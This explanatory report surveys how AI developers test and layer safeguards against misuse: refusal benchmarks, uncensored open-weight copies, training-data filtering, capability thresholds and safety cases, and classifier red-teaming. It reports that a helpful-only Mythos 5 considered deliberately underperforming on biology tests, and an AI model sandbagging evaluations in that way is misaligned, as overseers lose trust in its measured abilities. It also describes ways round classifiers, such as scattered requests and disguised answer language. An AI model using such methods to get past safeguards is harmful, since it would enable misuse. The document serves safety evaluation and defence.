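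The October 2026 edition was much bigger. Researchers put 627 requests to 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. The 627 seem to be 209 requests in three versions. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo* reports that the researchers made each of more than 200 requests three times, as a self-declared terrorist, as someone planning a clandestine operation and as a safety researcher.

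Each model got a score out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more serious subjects weighted more heavily. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Of the 134 models, 81 failed. Another 51 gave useful advice without failing outright, The National reports, and only two, both from Anthropic, provisionally passed.

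Failing a model for one complete answer in 627 is a strict test. It suits the threat because an attacker may need only one, but it makes the headline a poor guide to how bad the typical model is. LBC reports that 41 models gave at least four responses that a terrorist could use without further information, and 24 gave a complete answer to someone who had just announced that they intended to cause mass harm. Overall, though, self-declared terrorists got a usable response slightly less than 2% of the time, while self-declared safety researchers, who offered no proof, got one 16.9% of the time. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told The National that a model of this sort "has not been made safe. It has been made polite."

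The study also included 13 models with their refusals removed, and all 13 failed. The original Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, scored 97, while a modified copy scored about 3. When asked how to carry out an attack with a vehicle, the original declined and the modified copy gave an 18-point list.

The fall from 97 to 3 measures only the compliance half of the safety gap. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges in its report that it tested only whether models supply the requested material, not whether anyone could use it. The modified copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, will help with nearly anything, but the score doesn't measure how many of the 18 points were correct, or went beyond what a web search would have found. A newer, larger model could show the same fall and be far more dangerous afterwards. The study therefore establishes which column of FAR.AI's table a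 model belongs in, but not which row.

There is little evidence yet of what people do with the modified copies. CBS News reports that, apart from one extremist chatbot, the study found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. "The models" presumably means modified ones, because Tech Against Terrorism had already counted more than 30 public cases in which an AI tool assisted with terrorism or mass violence.

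### The case for refusals

Refusals are still useful. Once a developer has trained a model to refuse, refusals add almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas a classifier needs computing power for every message it reads. Testing refusals is also cheap. Hadley put the cost of running his benchmark at $500.

Refusals also stop people who make no effort to get round them. Fewer than 2% of the requests from a self-declared terrorist produced anything usable, and most of the original Llama models refused at least 95% of dangerous biology requests. Someone asking in anger, or a teenager asking out of curiosity, may give up at that point, but nobody has counted how many do. Records of cases in which AI helped an attacker leave out the people it turned away, so the benefit of refusals is hard to see in them.

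Unlike classifiers and account checks, refusals remain when someone downloads an open-weight model, but the user can avoid them by finding a modified copy. CBS News reports that in September 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, held more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or free of safeguards. According to Enter.co, a modified copy of a new model appears in less than three days on average, down from more than 24 days in 2024. Refusals in an open-weight model therefore delay a determined user very little, though they still apply to everyone who uses the original.

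Developers can also train models to make their refusals more robust. Models respond very differently to identical requests, as GPT-4o and o1 did in FAR.AI's case study and the 134 models did in October. Hadley told LBC that the best models "refuse almost everything". If some developers can get that result, the weak scores of others reflect choices or neglect more than a limit of the method. Developers have made much slower progress against people who alter a model's parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues cite later research that found that even safeguards built to resist such changes were relatively brittle.

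Refusals that are harder to get around can also block legitimate work. A model that turned down everyone who claimed to be a researcher would do better on the October benchmark but be less useful to actual researchers. Yacine Jernite, of Hugging Face, told CBS News that a modified model is not necessarily a harmful one, and gave his own company's experience as an example. When Hugging Face was investigating the July attack on its servers, advanced closed models treated the work as an attempted attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. A developer that relies on refusals alone has to set one level of refusal for both defenders and attackers, who often ask for the same thing. If it has other safeguards, such as checks on who holds an account, its models can refuse less.

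### From downloaded models to served ones

Most of the measurements above come from open-weight models, because anyone can alter these models and publish the results. This evidence applies only partly to GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals, which run on their developers' servers.

Evidence from open-weight models carries over best to served models on the question of whether refusal training removes knowledge. Developers also train served models to refuse, so a served model that declines a virology question may well have the knowledge to answer it. The developer can check by making a helpful-only model, but outsiders without access to one have to rely on the analogy with open-weight models.

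The 95% compliance rate doesn't carry over to served models, because Dombrowski and colleagues got it by altering the models, and ordinary customers of a served model can only send it text. Customers also have to get past any classifiers, and the company can close their accounts or fix any weakness it finds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that when FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four served models in July 2026, two models resisted every attack and the cost of success varied more than a hundredfold. None of the 21 open-weight models that Waterloo tested resisted every attack.

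The boundary between the two groups is not absolute. Some companies let customers fine-tune the models they serve, and Bowen and colleagues warn that people have bypassed the checks on such services and restored unsafe behaviour. They add that attacks researchers develop on open-weight models sometimes work on closed ones.

For a served model, the safety gap estimates how much depends on the safeguards. It should be read alongside an estimate of how likely those safeguards are to fail, which requires attacking the protected system. A model with a gap of 0.6 and safeguards that nobody has broken may be less dangerous to the public than one with a gap of 0.3 and safeguards that can be broken in an afternoon. If both companies lost control of their models' parameters, the model with the larger gap would probably be more dangerous.

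### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals and surrounding safeguards are both meant to control what a model does with dangerous knowledge. A developer can also try to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge by removing documents on subjects such as biological weapons from its training text. In FAR.AI's formula, this lowers accuracy instead of compliance, and removing the refusals afterwards would not restore the accuracy.

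*Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is the main test of the idea. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text that automated filters had stripped of material related to biological threats. The filtered models did little better than guessing on the most careful tests of that knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of built-in protection had withstood.

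That is a far better result than anyone has shown for refusals in an open-weight model. It also compares well with "unlearning", in which a developer trains a finished model to forget a subject, since Dombrowski and colleagues note that further training can bring back what a model has supposedly unlearned. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model can answer many of WMDP's biology questions from clues in the answer options, without knowing the biology, so they scored their models on a stricter subset. Those clues may account for some of the accuracy in FAR.AI's Llama results.

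Later work suggests that filtering may become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. On medical material, their largest filtered model performed like an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Their models, too, were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

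Filtering has a serious gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use the missing information when it was put into the prompt, so a model that can search the web may recover much of what the filter took out. A sufficiently capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the general science that remains. Filtering works better for some dangers than for others. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more harmful sits in a fairly small number of documents that most users will never miss. Hacking draws on ordinary programming and network administration, and a model without those would be of little use.

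A developer also has to choose what to filter before training begins, when it can't yet test what the model can do. If a test without safeguards later reveals a dangerous skill, the developer can't filter the training text without paying to train the model again. It can still use the result to choose filters for the next model and add other safeguards to this one. Tech Against Terrorism recommends that developers filter out hazardous knowledge and known terrorist content, but it would be hard to tell from its benchmark whether a company had done this well, because a model that refuses to answer and a model that doesn't know the answer can get the same score. To find out whether a filter has worked, the developer has to test the model with refusals turned off.

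## How test results decide on safeguards and release

After testing a model with its refusals off, a developer has to decide which safeguards to build and whether to release the model. The if-then rules in most safety policies are meant to settle both questions before the results come in. The developer describes a threat, such as a chemistry graduate making a known nerve agent with the model's help. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would make that threat much more serious, and tests the unprotected version against it. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before release.

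By the time the test scores arrive, the company has a finished product and a launch date, which give it an incentive to read ambiguous results generously. A rule written beforehand limits that freedom only if its wording is definite, but Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the 12 companies they studied had few or no numerical thresholds. Most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra help a model gives people beyond what they could get elsewhere. Someone then has to judge whether the test scores show meaningful uplift.

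### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 shows how one company decides on safeguards and release. The two products share parameters, but Fable 5, which is for the public, has extra safeguards for biology and hacking. Mythos 5 lacks them and goes only to a small number of vetted partners.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare human expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing a new weapon. With such a model, a well-funded team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

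For a CB-1 model, Anthropic uses classifiers that block answers as the model writes them, and it controls who can be exempted from them. It also pays outsiders who report weaknesses, gathers intelligence on attackers, prepares rapid responses to jailbreaks and guards the model's parameters against theft. It calls these protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic first used them for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, as a precaution. It had not shown that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer confidently rule it out.

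Anthropic's CB-1 decision on Mythos 5 shows that test scores alone do not decide whether a model is treated as reaching a threshold. The model scored 0.56 on virology questions that include images, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, for which Anthropic had set 0.80 as a notable result. It succeeded in designing DNA that would get past suppliers' checks for only 2 of 10 pathogens, when even Anthropic's lower level of concern required all 10. Anthropic still treated the model as CB-1, because expert testers had rated it highly and Anthropic had already failed to rule out CB-1 for weaker models.

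### Why Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might reach CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models and spent 16 hours working out how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

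Anthropic reads this as a sign that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only six teams, though, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all the teams had been equally good. Every team also had access to the model, so the exercise could not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Other results suggested lower risk. Reviewers rarely saw the model produce an approach they considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Five teams of three used a version without safeguards to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also gives less weight to good test results in general, because models tend to do better on well-defined tasks than in real work, and because getting the best science out of them takes a lot of expertise.

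The point about expertise is reasonable for a lone beginner but less convincing for CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams that could hire experts. Anthropic also expects better tools and prompts to fix some of the model's weaknesses, such as invented citations.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it. It also wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because a model can make a team of experts much faster without replacing any of them. Anthropic was unsure about both the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, but it treated the model as having crossed only CB-1.

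The wording of CB-2 had recently changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic RSP v3.3 Takes Effect May 26, Third Update in 90 Days* reports that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 26 May 2026. The system card, which came out two weeks later, applies that version. Mythos 5 seems to meet the old wording, by Anthropic's own description. That doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the new wording is arguably more precise. But Stelling and colleagues had already warned that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakening unless the company explains its reasons.

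Anthropic didn't treat the threshold as all or nothing. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers for advanced biology, which pass a question to the less capable Opus 4.8 when they detect a risky subject. Vetted researchers can apply for the full model. The switch inconveniences ordinary users, and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of biology questions that trigger it "sometimes comically" broad. These measures do little against theft. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the parameters, though it doesn't believe states are prioritizing this.

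Anthropic reached the same conclusion about later models. In July it placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 in the same range, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had built for Fable 5.

### A worst-case test for gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot fix its safeguards afterwards, so it has to work out beforehand how dangerous the most capable attackers could make the model. OpenAI attempted this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger of its two versions to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking.

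The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals through further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while answering specialist questions, including some about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the player must break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

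Wallace and colleagues compared the result with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. In biology, OpenAI's High level resembles CB-1, since it means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The researchers also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) to see how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

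The biology results show how refusals can hide what a model is able to do. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the near-final gpt-oss mostly refused and the released model scored zero. The specially trained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%, partly because it had more skill and partly because it didn't refuse. On finding errors in laboratory procedures, the trained model still fell short of human experts. It beat o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the rest. In separate tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

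The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin. In SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's own tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss.

The ordinary gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals made no difference, and the extra training produced only a small gain that could have been chance. None of the models completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but on a live network the failures would probably attract attention.

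Two findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Even after hostile training, gpt-oss performed below o3 on average, and o3 was below High. It also added little to what existing open-weight models could do.

### What the gpt-oss study could not rule out

The comparison with o3 depends on how well OpenAI simulated an attack. A government could spend far more than a few million dollars. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their tools were basic, and that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. For several biological datasets, the filtering had removed only about half the text. The study could not cover methods developed later, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the parameters when those appear.

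The comparison with other open-weight models is too harsh on gpt-oss in one respect. The researchers did not give the Chinese models any hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

However, if each release is judged only by the risk it adds, a large risk can build up in small steps, and better testing can't solve this. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last. Each can truthfully say it added very little, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. Wallace and colleagues raise this possibility and say developers should consider the total risk as well as the added risk. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by comparing it with o3, but that comparison used a fixed level of capability and didn't estimate how much harm the release would cause.

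### From an attacker's effort to expected harm

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer needs an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AISI, present one for an imaginary developer.

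The imaginary developer starts with a list of requests that an attacker would need the model to answer. Testers try to get useful answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long each tester takes to get past the safeguards. The testers have financial incentives to succeed and own no shares in the company. When they are caught, the developer lets them keep their accounts so that the test isn't slowed down, and adds the time a real attacker would lose opening a new account. A separate group of testers has measured that delay.

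The developer then has to estimate how many attackers would spend that much time. The safety case does this with a model of would-be attackers:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts each year, D is the expected harm from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after working for a time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates the expected harm with the protected model available and subtracts the expected harm if the model did not exist.

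The results of the unprotected test are an input to p(t). The developer uses them to estimate how quickly an attacker would progress with a model that answered everything, then adds the time needed to defeat the safeguards. Suppose an attack requires 60 answers and the attacker can use two a day. With an unprotected model, the attack takes 30 days. If the attacker must also spend a day and a half getting past the safeguards for each answer, it takes 120 days.

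### An invented example

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how such an argument can go wrong. Without safeguards, 20 people a year would get material help from a model towards a serious attack. The safeguards are hard enough to get past that only 1 in 20 of these people would keep trying until they succeeded. One person a year would therefore still get help, which is within the limit of two that the company set in advance.

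| What turns out differently | People helped each year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| 1 in 10 persists | 2 |
| 1 in 4 persists | 5 |
| 60 people, not 20, would have got help without safeguards | 3 |
| A published jailbreak defeats the safeguards for one month | About 2.6 |
| A published jailbreak defeats them for three months | About 5.8 |

The share of people who persist is probably the weakest of these assumptions. Testers can measure how many hours it takes to defeat a safeguard, but not how many hours somebody planning a mass killing would spend on it. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert opinion for this, and the experts have very few known cases to learn from. If the experts guess that 1 in 20 people persist when 1 in 4 do, the company releases a model that helps two and a half times as many people as it had agreed to accept.

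In the jailbreak rows, everyone who tries during the bad months gets help at once, which exaggerates the danger from slow attacks. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers need at least two weeks, and often months. Testers keep looking for weaknesses after release, and the developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within a month. In one simulation with example values, risk took three months to pass the limit after someone released a universal jailbreak, so responding within a month was fast enough.

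This doesn't work for quicker attacks. At its fastest, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in less than six hours, so a developer that took a month to respond to a hacking jailbreak would be far too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

They also assume that the model is dangerous only when used by novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Mythos 5 would not fit this safety case, because Anthropic thinks the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic has also encountered skilled users. According to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company described five cases in September 2026 involving biological research that could have aided weapons development, and said it had disrupted attempts by researchers. Their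 motives may have been harmless, but an attacker model that includes only novices would leave out anyone with their skills.

Clymer and colleagues call their attacker model a toy with very uncertain values, and say that some of its assumptions are false. They suggest choosing values that overstate the risk, though a developer that overstates it too much will raise false alarms and burden itself unnecessarily. The calculation is still useful because critics can see which number to dispute. A company that says only that its safeguards are "robust" has also made assumptions about how long attackers persist, but nobody else can check them.

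### When the test is wrong

If a test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards, and users have harmless requests refused. If the test makes the model look less capable than it is, the model falls below the threshold and the developer releases it with too little protection. A formal threshold can make this second mistake harder to notice, because everyone has followed the policy.

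Anthropic's CB-2 tests could have underestimated its models' abilities. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or deliberately underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, although Anthropic thinks this had no significant effect on its conclusions. Outside reviewers of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 noted that, in a test of designing genetic sequences, the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, while the human competitors had two to three hours, which the reviewers valued at two to ten times as much. A larger budget might have improved the model's score. The reviewers also worried that some of the exercises relied heavily on the opinions of fewer than ten experts.

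The safeguards that a threshold triggers can also fail. Anthropic correctly decided that its models needed biological classifiers, but did not apply them to everyone who could use the models. The Next Web reports, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, that from May 2025 until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. When Anthropic searched the old conversations, it found 62 high-risk ones that came from neither its own staff nor deliberate testing, and staff who read them saw no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic's February report had overlooked these platforms, and the company has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

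### Who sets and grades the test

Anthropic wrote the CB-2 threshold and ran most of the tests, and one of its employees, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final judgement. The company would have lost time or money if that judgement had been different. Outsiders therefore have reason to want evidence beyond the company's own assurance, though none of this shows that the judgement was wrong.

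The policies give outsiders little to check. Stelling and colleagues assessed them in 2025 and found no company that had set a clear, measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any outside verification that these safeguards were good enough, and both made it optional. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also let them consider competitors' standards, so weak safeguards at one company could give another a reason to weaken its own.

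Developers can reasonably reply that they know their models best, and that nobody has much experience of setting thresholds for abilities that didn't exist a year earlier. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that managing these risks should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and a company that could never revise a threshold would be stuck with its early mistakes. To show good faith, Anthropic can also point out that it published the strongest evidence against its own CB-2 judgement, added safeguards that the judgement didn't strictly require, and disclosed the failure on its contractor platforms.

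Candour helps outsiders find weak points in a company's argument, but they still see only what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for external review of its risk reports, and the first results suggest that such reviews can be more than a formality. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used some unpublished material from Anthropic to examine the part of the company's February report on whether its models could automate research in dangerous fields. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe to be very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support that judgement. A badly supported conclusion can still be correct, and METR's later tests of Mythos 5 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model had not crossed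 the company's threshold for automated research.

Chemical and biological risks have had less of this scrutiny. Outside organisations helped test Mythos 5. The consultancy Deloitte, for instance, supplied expert testers, and SecureBio helped design some of the automated tests. But Anthropic decided what the results meant. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not done so. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But they were troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of these risks for the new model, and they had to judge the risks from the evidence it had published.

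## How safeguards are layered and whether the layers hold

Adding more safeguards to a dangerous model helps only if each one catches something the others miss. Since 2025, Anthropic has published enough about its classifiers and their failures to give some idea of how often that happens.

### One request through the system

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. An input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model answers. If it doesn't, the model may refuse, as it was trained to. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier scores the text as it appears and can cut it off. The harmful answer gets through only if all three safeguards fail.

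After the model answers, the developer's software can review the conversation along with others from the same account, and staff can close the account. This is too late to withhold the first answer, but it may prevent later ones, which matters because making a weapon takes many answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes layered safeguards. OpenAI trains the models to refuse, and "activation classifiers" monitor the internal activity of the two larger models and can interrupt an answer. Other software scans certain conversations in real time, and automated systems look for patterns across conversations that no single exchange would reveal. OpenAI says its hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. They also block some people who are doing nothing wrong, so OpenAI lets users retry a blocked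 prompt on a less capable model.

Later review can also correct a classifier that is too strict. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff had spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. In a test on hundreds of invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East, but a further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The test did not resemble ordinary use. Judging by its published scores, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas few real conversations are about nuclear weapons at all.

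### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10% of harmful exchanges. The share that gets past both is:

missed by both = missed by the input classifier × share of those that the output classifier also misses

When an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10% of harmful exchanges when tested alone, the share that gets past both depends on how much their misses overlap. If the misses are independent, the output classifier misses 10% of the exchanges that the input classifier missed, so 1% of harmful exchanges get through (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). If it misses half of them, 5% get through (0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05). In the worst case, both miss exactly the same exchanges, and the output classifier adds nothing.

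A developer that tests its layers separately and multiplies their failure rates could therefore underestimate the combined failure rate by a factor of five or even ten, so it has to test the layers together.

The difference between 1% and 5% matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of getting through at least once. At 5%, 14 would be enough. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they should do better. An account ban is useful even after a successful attack, because it limits how many attempts someone gets.

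Two classifiers trained on the same examples tend to fail on the same requests. If the examples include no requests disguised in a particular way, neither classifier has had a chance to learn that disguise, and a wrong label teaches both the same error. Classifiers built from related language models may also share gaps from those models' original training. Attackers make this worse because they search for wording that defeats every layer at once.

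### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution", or list of rules, it uses to generate training examples. The rules, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), are in ordinary English and state both what is allowed and what is forbidden. In the example for chemical weapons, a model may list common medicines or explain high-school chemistry, but it may not help someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

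A helpful-only model then writes requests that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. Researchers also give a helpful-only model descriptions of existing attacks and have it invent new ones. Finally, they add a large amount of harmless text and train two classifiers on all of it. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

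At each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a set level. Because the classifier runs while the model is writing, customers can read the reply as it is written.

Capability evaluations use the helpful-only model to find out how dangerous Claude is. Here, it supplies the harmful text that the classifiers learn to recognise, which a model that refused would not write. When researchers later grade an attack, they also compare the answer with what the helpful-only model would have said. So even a developer with no interest in measuring dangerous capabilities would want an unprotected version to build and test this kind of safeguard.

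### A prototype that almost nobody could use

In the best-known result from the January 2025 paper, people spent over 3,000 hours attacking the system without finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets useful answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for an attack that worked on all ten of its test questions, and paid out $95,000 in total.

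None of the 113 reports that participants submitted got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that the helpful-only model gave, though nine got that much detail on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the helpful-only model, no report succeeded on more than five. Their central estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours (with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417), based partly on participants' own accounts of their hours, which may be too high.

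But the system that survived this test was a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for any company to sell. Refusing so much also made the test easier to survive.

Many of the better attacks exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifiers. Participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that earned marks through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in how Anthropic had connected the parts of the system, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

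Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the target. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a beginner needs reliable help with almost every step and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Their most successful attacker got full answers to six of the ten questions. If someone had a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

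This reply is reasonable for beginners but much weaker for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step, because the chemist needs only a single answer and can check it. Some steps are also easier to extract than others. Over 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included one to the hardest.

### The version built for customers

Anthropic also built an improved version with a longer list of permitted subjects, different cut-offs and smaller classifiers. Sharma and colleagues tested this version against automated attacks about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of the attacks succeeded when the model had only refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded when it also had the classifiers.

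The improved version raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. When the researchers applied the same method to a broader set of weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

Anthropic had not shown that any single system both withstood 3,000 hours of attack and refused only 0.38% more traffic, though readers can easily combine the results that way. People spent those hours attacking the prototype. The 0.38% figure is for the improved version, which had faced only automated attacks and a replay of attempts that people had designed against the prototype.

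According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, a public challenge followed from 3 to 10 February 2025 on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and participants had to get through eight levels, each with its own question. Anthropic reports that this time a universal jailbreak was found. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* records that in May the company moved its paid testing to the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

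### What each layer contributed

Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the attempts against the prototype and replayed them with different layers in place. This gives a rare set of scores for the same attacks:

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% |
| Model with refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

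Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of what remained. This is strong evidence that, at least for this model, the classifiers gave far more protection than refusal training against people trying to get round both.

The helpful-only score is low because many participants had changed their questions so much that even a model with no refusals gave a harmless answer. The replay also can't show whether the two classifiers' misses were independent. The output classifier was run only on what had got past the input classifier, so the researchers can't tell from the replay how often it fails on its own.

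DeepSeek made a similar comparison for its open-weight model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. With the company's external "risk control system", the rating rises to "superior". The change is in the same direction as in Anthropic's results, although DeepSeek was judging its own product. People who download R1 and run it without the risk control system get only the moderate level of safety.

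### The redesign of January 2026

A year after the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material and have the model put it back together. They could also have the model disguise the language of its answer so that it looked innocent to an output classifier that had not seen the question.

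These disguises can also make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions without them, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this kind. An attacker who defeats the safeguards may therefore get a much worse assistant than the helpful-only model. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

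Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust than the old pair of classifiers but took 50% more compute to run. The researchers then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that the exchange classifier would check only suspicious exchanges.

In this arrangement, called a cascade, the second classifier takes more computing and sees only the exchanges that the first one flags. An attacker who fools either of them therefore gets through. If each independently missed 10% of attacks, the cascade would miss 19%, compared with 1% if both checked every exchange and either could block it. To reduce this problem, Anthropic set the first classifier to flag exchanges readily. It flagged about a tenth of all traffic, including the vast majority of known attacks. False alarms at this stage use some computing time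 but don't block anyone.

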